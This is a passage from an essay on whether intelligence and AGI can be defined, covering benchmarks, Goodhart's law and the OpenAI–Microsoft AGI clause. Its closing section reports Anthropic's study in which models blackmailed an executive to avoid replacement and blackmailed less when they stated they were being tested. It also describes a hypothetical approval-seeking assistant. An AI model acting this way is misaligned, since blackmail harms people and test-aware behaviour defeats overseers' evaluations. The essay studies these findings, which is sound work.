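Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li follow Anderson in describing three ways that values affect intelligence tests, and they argue that values affect AI benchmarks in the same ways.

Nobody can test a system on everything, so the choice of tasks in a benchmark always reflects somebody's view of what is worth testing. SuperGLUE, a benchmark from 2019, averages scores on eight language tasks and presents this average as a measure of progress towards general understanding of English. HELM, a later benchmark from Stanford, also includes the detection of abusive language. HELM states that its tasks were chosen for their importance to society and that others might choose differently.

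Values also affect what counts as a valid test. Psychologists often defend a test by showing that it predicts something important, and people disagree about what is important. Psychologists also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on the harm that mistakes would do. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 children need special teaching. With one pass mark, a test finds 45 of them but also selects 95 children who don't need it. With another, it finds 30 but also selects 19 who don't need it. A school can't choose between the pass marks from statistics alone, because the choice depends on whether it is worse to leave a child without help or to put a child in the wrong class.

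The last is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to pursue. If teachers expect little of some pupils, those pupils may lose interest and then do badly on the next test, which seems to confirm the expectation. Something similar can happen with machines, because researchers put money and effort into the methods that do well on popular benchmarks, and those methods then improve faster. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that nobody knows how well some neglected methods would do with the same investment. This is a serious warning about interpreting scores, but it supports their thesis less directly, because a test of something purely descriptive, such as height, could also have effects if schools gave tall children better teachers.

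*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) extends the argument to AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues thought that other kinds of work mattered too, but left out physical tasks. Each choice favours some abilities over others. Even people who want only a common vocabulary for comparing systems make such choices, because they have to decide which abilities to include.

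The 2024 paper also says that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence "because of conflicting values", which goes too far. Baisini (2020), in *Conceptual schemes and human (inter)action*, argues more specifically that disputes over measuring intelligence rest on rival ideas of success, science and education. That fits the arguments over IQ tests in schools much better than it fits the book of right answers. Block and Vastola could agree completely about what makes a life successful or a school fair and still disagree about whether a device that only looks things up is intelligent.

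### Escaping into a technical term

In 2019, the psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed that if cultures and experts can't agree on what "intelligence" covers, researchers can study *g* instead. Statistical analysis would then determine the boundaries of *g*.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that *g* is only one of the things intelligence researchers study. Researchers also study the broad abilities below it, such as working memory, and the number and content of these abilities vary with the set of tests. Statistics also can't show that *g* matters enough to study, or that a school should use it to sort children.

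However, strong evidence indicates that *g* depends little on the choice of tests. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported that when 436 adults took three different sets of mental tests, the *g* factors from the three sets correlated at 0.99 or higher. Choosing among those sets according to one's values would therefore have barely changed how the adults ranked. But the sets all came from psychologists with broadly similar ideas of what a mental test is, and none tested, for example, tact or skill at football.

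So the technical term removes some of the value judgements. Researchers still need values to decide that *g* deserves attention, but they also need them to decide to study earthquakes, and that doesn't make an earthquake's strength a matter of opinion. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept part of this. They say that once researchers have chosen their tasks and standards, only considerations that bear on truth should decide what the results are. But the technical term doesn't make *g* the answer to the everyday question of what intelligence is. Calling *g* "intelligence" praises it, which reopens the argument over whether it deserves that praise.

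### The case against the comparison

Critics of the comparison have three further arguments, and together they are powerful.

Intelligence is useful for almost any goal. A doctor and a poisoner want opposite things, but both do better if they understand how the body works. People who disagree about what to aim for can therefore agree that one person is better than another at achieving her aims. Morality has no similar common ground, because the disagreement is about what to aim for. This broadly useful ability also seems to be a real feature of people. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people can learn to solve a vastly wider range of problems than Deep Blue could. It treats generality as a matter of degree, so nobody has to find the exact point where it begins.

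Test scores also predict outcomes outside the test, including success at school and work and length of life. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that these outcomes matter only because people value them. They are right about why we care, but whether the scores predict these outcomes doesn't depend on what people value. Someone who saw no value in a long life could still check whether people with high scores live longer.

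The most important argument is that human abilities correlate, which makes the choice of tasks matter less. Suppose there are ten abilities, each with a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.5. One psychologist adds up five of them and another adds up the other five. Each total has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15, and the covariance between the totals (how far they vary together) is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5. The correlation between the totals is therefore 12.5/15, or 0.83. The two psychologists have no tasks in common but still rank people in much the same order. If the abilities were unrelated, the correlation would be zero.

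A 2006 study by Visser, Ashton and Vernon found that even Howard Gardner's separate intelligences were closely related to general intelligence, except for musical and bodily skill, according to *Education without intelligence* (Gatley, 2025).

Moral qualities seem to correlate with one another less strongly than mental abilities do. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American children chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found an average correlation of about 0.23 between the different tests of honesty. By the same arithmetic, the totals from two sets of five such tests would correlate at about 0.6. These results describe how children behave, not what honesty means, but they suggest that someone judging character has to think harder about which tests to include than someone measuring intelligence does.

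The claim about values is still true, but these arguments make it much less troubling, at least for comparisons between people. Somebody has to choose the tasks, but most reasonable choices give similar results. Machines can have much more uneven abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. When abilities are this uneven, a different choice of tasks can reverse a ranking, and the need to choose weights, which Legg and Hutter's formula couldn't remove, becomes a real obstacle. Defining general intelligence therefore resembles defining ethics more closely when the definition has to cover machines than when it covers only people.

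### Disputes that evidence doesn't end

In 1956 Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts. People who argue over whether a government is truly democratic, or whether a pile of bricks is art, can all know the facts and understand the word. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine and sometimes gave people good reasons to change sides, but that no general principle could end them. He gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind.

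| Gallie's condition | Does "intelligence" meet it? |
|---|---|
| People use the word to credit a valuable achievement | Mostly, though it can also name an ability that nobody has used |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: learning, memory, reasoning and others |
| Rivals can rank the parts differently | Yes |
| New circumstances can change it in ways nobody could predict | Yes: computer chess changed what people took as a sign of it |
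| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and uses the word against them | Yes among AI researchers, rarely in everyday talk |
| All sides look back to an original example whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| The rivalry helps to maintain or improve what the original example achieved | Doubtful |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that intelligence meets several of Gallie's conditions but leaves open whether there is a shared original example, for which the human mind is the obvious candidate. According to LessWrong's entry on general intelligence, people can point to what needs explaining before they have any theory of it: the huge variety of things humans have learned to do, compared with other animals. Nearly everyone in the debate would accept the human mind as an example, but Gallie also required a tradition whose authority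 the rivals all claim to inherit, as democrats do with past struggles against privilege. Wang and Chollet want definitions that help people build or measure something, and neither claims to be more faithful to the human mind than the other.

Although the comparison with ethics holds only in part, Aguilera Briones uses it to predict that better evidence about what machines can do will not, by itself, end the argument over AGI. As an example, he tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that only a definition based on performance supports the claim. Definitions based on psychological tests or on learning new skills don't, and those based on economic value need evidence about jobs that nobody had supplied. He chose the definitions and did the grading himself, and says that others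 still have to repeat the exercise. But the main point doesn't depend on his grades, because the definitions require measuring different things.

Neither Gallie nor Aguilera Briones takes the further step of concluding that there is no fact about which machines are generally intelligent. Definitions that measure different quantities may just show that one word has several meanings. Carnap found two meanings of "probability", and there are facts about both. Similarly, there are facts about which mental tasks a machine can do, and the only thing missing is a fact about which of those tasks the word "intelligence" has to cover.

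In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers described a way to check for this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the people arguing still disagree about anything. If we ban "intelligent", Block and Vastola can agree that the book gives perfect answers, that it never learns and that somebody else did the work, and they may have nothing left to argue about. But two people arguing about the surgeon would still disagree without the word "wrong", because one wants to stop her and the other doesn't, and they have to settle what to do.

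The clearest difference between the two subjects is that disputes over what counts as intelligent are often partly about what the word means, while many moral disputes are not. The exceptions arise when something depends on the label, such as a school place or a legal duty that applies only to AGI. In those cases, people who stopped using the label would still have an ethical disagreement about who should get the place or which machines the law should cover.

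### Doing without the word

In *Education without intelligence* (2025), the philosopher of education Jane Gatley proposes such a ban for schools. She argues that teachers should stop using the word "intelligent", as they already avoid "stupid". At the English schools where she used to teach, new pupils sat tests much like intelligence tests. The schools used the results to set each pupil's targets, to judge teachers, and eventually to predict grades for universities.

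She accepts that the concept is useful for selecting students and finding out who needs support, but thinks it does too much harm. A low score damages a child's confidence, and the tests partly measure circumstances. She cites a 1979 study by Robert Serpell, in which English children did better at a task when using pen and paper, Zambian children did better when using wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay. The concept did worse harm in the past, when Goddard used intelligence tests to declare 3 per cent of Americans "feebleminded" and 33 states passed laws under which doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people in institutions.

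Gatley considers three ways to repair the concept of intelligence before abandoning it. Teachers could judge each pupil's aptitude for theoretical work, but their prejudices would affect the result. They could adopt Gardner's several intelligences, but most of these are correlated, so the same children would still be rated poorly. Or they could follow Catherine Malabou, who treats intelligence as a property of communities, but this would not help them decide which child needs support.

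Her alternative is competence, meaning how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time. She gives the example of a student who wants to study medicine. If the school relies on a low intelligence score, it has to tell the student that she is the wrong sort of candidate, whereas with a poor mark in a relevant science test, the teacher can discuss what went wrong and what might help.

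The second conversation is plainly better, but measuring competence has some of the same faults. Science marks also depend on a family's money and the quality of the school, and a bad mark can upset a child just as much. Measures of competence are least useful in cases like Binet's, where a child has learned little and the school wants to know why. A test of ability, however imperfect, may show that a pupil with poor marks could do much more with better teaching. Gatley limits her proposal to education and accepts that people may want the concept of intelligence elsewhere, for example to compare chimpanzees with cows.

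In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe suggested a similar ban for moral philosophers, who would stop calling actions "morally wrong" and use more specific words such as "untruthful" and "unjust". Both proposals replace a general verdict with more informative ones, but people still face the hardest decision, which is how to weigh those verdicts against each other. Someone who knows that a lie would be untruthful but kind must still decide whether to tell it, just as a medical school that knows how good each applicant is at chemistry and at talking to frightened patients must decide how much to count each skill.

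## Building towards something that has not been defined

Engineers have worked on artificial intelligence without waiting for philosophers and psychologists to agree on what intelligence is. Several writers defend this approach by citing things that people used or built long before anyone could define them. In each case, it matters how those people could tell they were making progress.

### Number, cars, flight and strength

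In MIRI's essay on intelligence, Luke Muehlhauser quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković, who points out that mathematicians properly defined "number" only in the twentieth century, thousands of years after people began to count. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1943 account of the square root of minus one. Mathematicians used it for two hundred years before they understood what it meant, because it shortened their work and led to correct results.

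Mathematicians could tell that results obtained with √−1 were correct without knowing what √−1 was. In the sixteenth century, Rafael Bombelli applied a standard formula to the equation x³ = 15x + 4 and got an expression containing √−121, which is not an ordinary number. He calculated with it anyway and reduced the expression to (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1), where the √−1 terms cancel and leave 4. Anyone can check this answer, since 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 are both 64.

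Mathematicians had more trouble when they had no such check. In the eighteenth century they disagreed about the endless sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … seems to give 0, while grouping them as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − … seems to give 1. Leibniz argued for a half. Mathematicians had nothing to test these answers against, so they needed to define the sum of an endless series to settle the matter.

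Muehlhauser's other example is the self-driving car. A modified Studebaker of 1955 could brake for obstacles, but could steer itself only through pre-programmed turns. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. It is unclear which car was the first to count as self-driving, but this didn't stop engineers from making progress. They could measure that progress by how often a car crashed, got stuck or needed help, even when it was unclear how much each improvement would matter in the long run. Muehlhauser says in a footnote that AI researchers also have many precise measures of progress, but that it is difficult to know how much an improvement on any of them contributes to AGI.

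The definition of a self-driving car mattered once a law depended on it. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under the state's definition, because a person had to sit behind the wheel and monitor them. California disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars.

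The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein prefers a comparison with flight, which Vastola heard him make in a talk. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles in about 39 minutes. The Wrights didn't need to settle whether this was real flying to build a better aeroplane, though a critic could have objected that birds had much finer control. Sohl-Dickstein argues that we likewise don't need a precise definition of intelligence to see AI models improving.

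The Wrights could do without a definition because everyone agreed that flying further and for longer was better. These measures were incomplete, since a cannonball also travels a long way and a balloon can stay up for hours, but nobody trying to build an aeroplane would have been satisfied with either. The measures were also hard to cheat. Nobody could keep a heavy machine in the air for 39 minutes without solving most of the problems of flight, whereas a language model can get a high mark in an exam because the questions were in its training data.

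AI researchers can also be sure of progress when a new model at least matches the old one in every domain they test, as GPT-5 did with GPT-4 in the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues. When a new model improves in some abilities and gets worse in others, researchers have no way to judge progress as simple as the Wrights' stopwatch and tape measure.

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence with strength. He describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. One word can cover all these claims because they are usually true or false together. The word works less well for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might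 lift more but lose a fight between them. Alexander says that if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, people could fairly abandon the word.

He argues that "intelligence" is about as useful. Scores on the verbal and math parts of the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, while people's grip strength in their left and right hands correlates at 0.76.

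The comparison with strength works well for people but not for machines. A person's muscles tend to be strong or weak together because they share a body, a diet and a supply of hormones. A crane can lift far more than Tyson but can't throw a punch or open a jar. Engineers state what each machine can do, without needing to know whether a crane is stronger overall than a hydraulic press. Alexander points out that GPT-4 beat earlier models on both parts of the SAT, but, as with Krakauer's benchmarks, steady improvement could explain this without any general ability.

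He also argues that the vague idea of intelligence has been fruitful. For years, many researchers tried to build expert knowledge of language or vision into their programs by hand. OpenAI instead used a large network with a lot of computing power and data, and got better results. But OpenAI's engineers trained the network for an exact target, predicting the next word of a text. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of 1/2 gets a penalty of 1 bit, and one that gives it 1/8 gets a penalty of 3 bits. Because this target was precisely defined, the engineers could reduce the average penalty without defining intelligence, and many other abilities improved as the penalty fell.

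### A rule that nobody wrote down

Engineers can also aim at something they can't define by giving a program examples, as a teacher does in an ostensive definition. A program can learn to recognise photographs of cats this way.

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers for the colour and brightness of each dot. A program combines these numbers in several stages, using adjustable settings called weights, and produces a probability that the photograph shows a cat. At first the weights are random, so the answers are useless. People have already labelled thousands of photographs, and after each answer the training procedure compares the answer with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

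A toy version needs only two weights. Suppose the program receives two numbers about each photograph. One is 1 if the animal has pointed ears and 0 if it doesn't, and the other is 1 if there is grass and 0 if there isn't. The program multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get *z*, and gives the probability of a cat as

1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Both weights start at 0, so the first answer is 0.5 whatever the photograph shows. After each photograph, the procedure adds (label − answer) × input to each weight, where the label is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. Suppose the first photograph shows a cat indoors. The error is 0.5, so the weight for ears rises to 0.5. The second shows a dog with floppy ears on a lawn, and the weight for grass falls to −0.5. After one more photograph of each kind, the weights are about 0.88 and −0.88, and the program gives an indoor cat a probability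 of 0.71.

The program's trained weights are its rule for what counts as a cat, although nobody has defined a cat for it or written down a rule. In Arbital's terms, the weights are the intension of the program's concept, and the photographs it classifies as cats are the extension. The extension will almost certainly leave out some photographs that we would call cats and include some that we wouldn't.

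For example, if the program is given a photograph of a cat on a lawn, the two weights cancel, *z* is 0, and it gives a probability of 0.5. Training it on more indoor cats and outdoor dogs, in equal numbers, doesn't help, because the weights grow by equal amounts in opposite directions. The examples don't determine whether "cat" means an animal with pointed ears or an animal away from grass. A real network with millions of weights might give a confident answer for the new photograph, but the examples would not have determined that answer either.

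This is easy to fix for cats. People agree about which animals are cats even if they can't define them, so somebody can add correctly labelled photographs of cats on lawns. It is much harder for intelligence. Our clear examples are people and other animals, in which learning, memory and reasoning usually come together to some degree. A machine that is excellent at mathematics but can't remember yesterday is like the cat on the lawn. We can't tell from the familiar examples whether to call it intelligent, and the people who would have to label it disagree.

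### When people aim at the measure

The toy program also shows what happens when somebody tries to get the highest score from a learned rule. Suppose we let the number for ears go above 1 if the ears are unusually large. A drawing of nothing but ears, ten times the normal size, gets a *z* of 8.8 and a probability of 0.9998, which is much higher than the score of any real cat. Pointed ears were a good sign of a cat only while nobody was choosing pictures to get a high score.

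Goodhart's law generalises this problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same thing happens when schools teach to the test or companies compete for a place on a leaderboard.

Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick is a well-documented example. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In April 2025 Meta announced a rating that put Maverick in second place. But that rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version that Meta released came 32nd when the site tested it.

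*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before it launched Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing only the best result would inflate a score even without any tuning. If the ratings of 27 equally good models each have a random error of typically about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. The company will then seem to have improved its model even if all the versions were equally good.

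The votes still showed which answers visitors preferred, but they became a poor guide to the quality of the model that customers would get. A precise definition of intelligence would not have prevented this, since people can game a precise target too. But people notice such a failure only if they have some idea of what the measure was supposed to track. In this case, everybody could see that the released model was not the one that had placed second. If a model's score on a test of "general intelligence" rose in the same way, its makers and critics might not agree that anything had gone wrong.

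### Giving up the single goal

Some researchers would respond by dropping AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that pursuing AGI makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on. Because they all use the same term, they seem to agree on a goal when they don't. Claims about a vague goal are also hard to refute. The paper criticises researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" without asking whether this was anything like human imagination.

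Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that money and luck often determine which goals researchers adopt. A top score on a popular benchmark brings attention and funding even if it is a poor predictor of how the system will perform in use. They doubt that ARC-AGI avoids this problem, because press coverage makes it another score to chase. They coin the term "generality debt" for the habit of calling a tool general to postpone deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system meant for every possible task has no specific conditions to test it under.

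They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and let more people help choose them, including the people the technology will affect.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI rather than abandon the goal. Morris and colleagues did this with their levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of automation for cars. People could attach particular risks to each level, which would make explicit why they care about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out this approach succeeding. They answer that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

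Their case for having many goals is stronger than their case for specific ones. Having many goals helps because a trick that works on one measure will often fail on the others. But a top score on a benchmark is already about as specific as a goal can be, and chasing it is one of the practices they criticize, so making goals more specific could give researchers more targets to game.

For anyone who still wants a single goal, the critics also propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is no easier to define than AGI. They would accept this, since they want people to argue openly and democratically about what counts as a benefit. But if researchers can usefully aim to benefit people while that argument continues, the lack of a definition does not by itself disqualify AGI as a goal. To reject AGI, the critics have to rely on their other objections, about hype and about who gets to choose.

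### Deciding that the goal has been reached

Vastola thinks we should treat intelligence as a matter of degree, with no line between things that have it and things that don't. Somebody who can't prove Fermat's Last Theorem may be able to prove one case of it, and somebody who can't do that may still know how to solve simple equations or count. We can measure improvement anywhere on such a scale without saying where intelligence begins.

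But people sometimes need to know whether a goal has been reached, and then they need a clear threshold. Even the Wright brothers had this problem. In 1914 the Smithsonian Institution backed a rival claim that an earlier machine by Samuel Langley, which had crashed on its launches in 1903, had been the first aeroplane "capable" of sustained flight with a person on board. Timing flights could not settle whether being capable of flight was enough. Orville Wright was so angry that he later sent the brothers' 1903 aeroplane to a museum in London.

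An undefined goal can also change while people work towards it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with them. AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when they got there, which would make the goal hard for the company to miss.

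For years, a great deal of money in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on when AGI arrived. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quoted OpenAI's rule that its board would decide when it had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover.

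Microsoft's rights therefore depended on how six people at OpenAI interpreted words such as "most" and "valuable". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press report that a 2023 agreement between the companies instead defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This standard is far easier to apply than the charter's, but it has little to do with intelligence, since the oil company Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in profit in 2022 alone.

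On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. The two companies announced another agreement on 27 April.

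| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No mention |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
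| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |

In the April statement, the companies said that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". They mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The statement supports this for the payments and for the licence to models and products, but the companies did not say what had happened to the rule about research methods. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported at the end of October that the April agreement still required OpenAI to pay until 2030.

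The clause gave the two companies opposing interests in how "AGI" was interpreted. According to Infobae, OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, though neither company has publicly confirmed the figure. At that rate, an early verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would have saved it $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue, at Microsoft's expense. A panel could have made the verdict more impartial, but its members would still have had to decide what counted as AGI. The companies solved the problem by replacing the AGI condition with fixed dates, which don't need interpretation.

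Governments can't always do the same, because a law about dangerous machines has to apply to the ones that are dangerous. Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by naming the abilities that worry them, such as helping someone make a weapon. They would still have to choose a threshold, but they could argue about the harm instead of what AGI means.

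### Feedback about values

Engineers improve a machine's abilities by giving it examples and correcting its mistakes. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it is much harder to teach a machine ethical values this way. If a machine wrongly believes that a bridge can carry a lorry, the bridge collapses and the mistake is obvious. If it has a poor method of forming beliefs, it will make many bad predictions, and training can correct the method. But a machine with the wrong values may predict everything accurately, so its observations give it no reason to value something else.

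Suppose one assistant's goal is to give true answers, and another's is to give answers that users approve of. As long as users can check every answer, they approve of the true ones, so both assistants give the same answers and get the same rewards in training. Their trainers can't tell them apart, just as no one could tell from indoor cats and outdoor dogs whether ears or grass mattered. The assistants start to differ when users ask something they can't check, such as whether a new drug will still seem safe in twenty years. Making the second assistant more capable may then only make it better at winning approval. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine's abilities would carry over to new situations more reliably than the values its makers had tried to give it.

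This difference also affects the measurement of intelligence. When a machine fails at a task, its makers learn that it lacks some ability, but they don't learn how much that task should count compared with another.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that people's moral judgements are facts that a machine can learn. Companies train language models on novels, court reports and advice columns, which are full of these judgements. If a model predicts that the characters in a story will applaud a betrayal, the prediction will usually be inaccurate, and training will correct it. A model can therefore learn what people consider wrong much as it learns that Paris is the capital of France.

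Recent evidence suggests that models have learned a lot of this. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that GPT-4o could write moral advice that readers found convincing, but not that the advice was better. A machine trained only to win approval would also do well in such a study.

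*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung et al., 2025), however, found that models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. If a model answers "no" both when someone asks whether to report a friend and when she asks whether to stay silent, she can't use its answers as a moral judgement.

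Even a model that predicted our moral judgements perfectly might not act on them. A con artist, for example, needs to know what his victims consider honest to deceive them. Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine's goals, so evidence of its ability to predict moral judgements does not refute it. That ability would still be useful to engineers who could get a machine to act on its predictions.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) shows that a language model can judge an action unethical and still take it. Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email account, where they could read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies often did so too. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail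 was unethical and then went ahead. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said they knew of no such case in real use, so the percentages don't measure how often models would behave like this outside the experiment.

Engineers can train models not to blackmail and then measure whether they do it less. But this measurement is also subject to Goodhart's law, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In another version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested.
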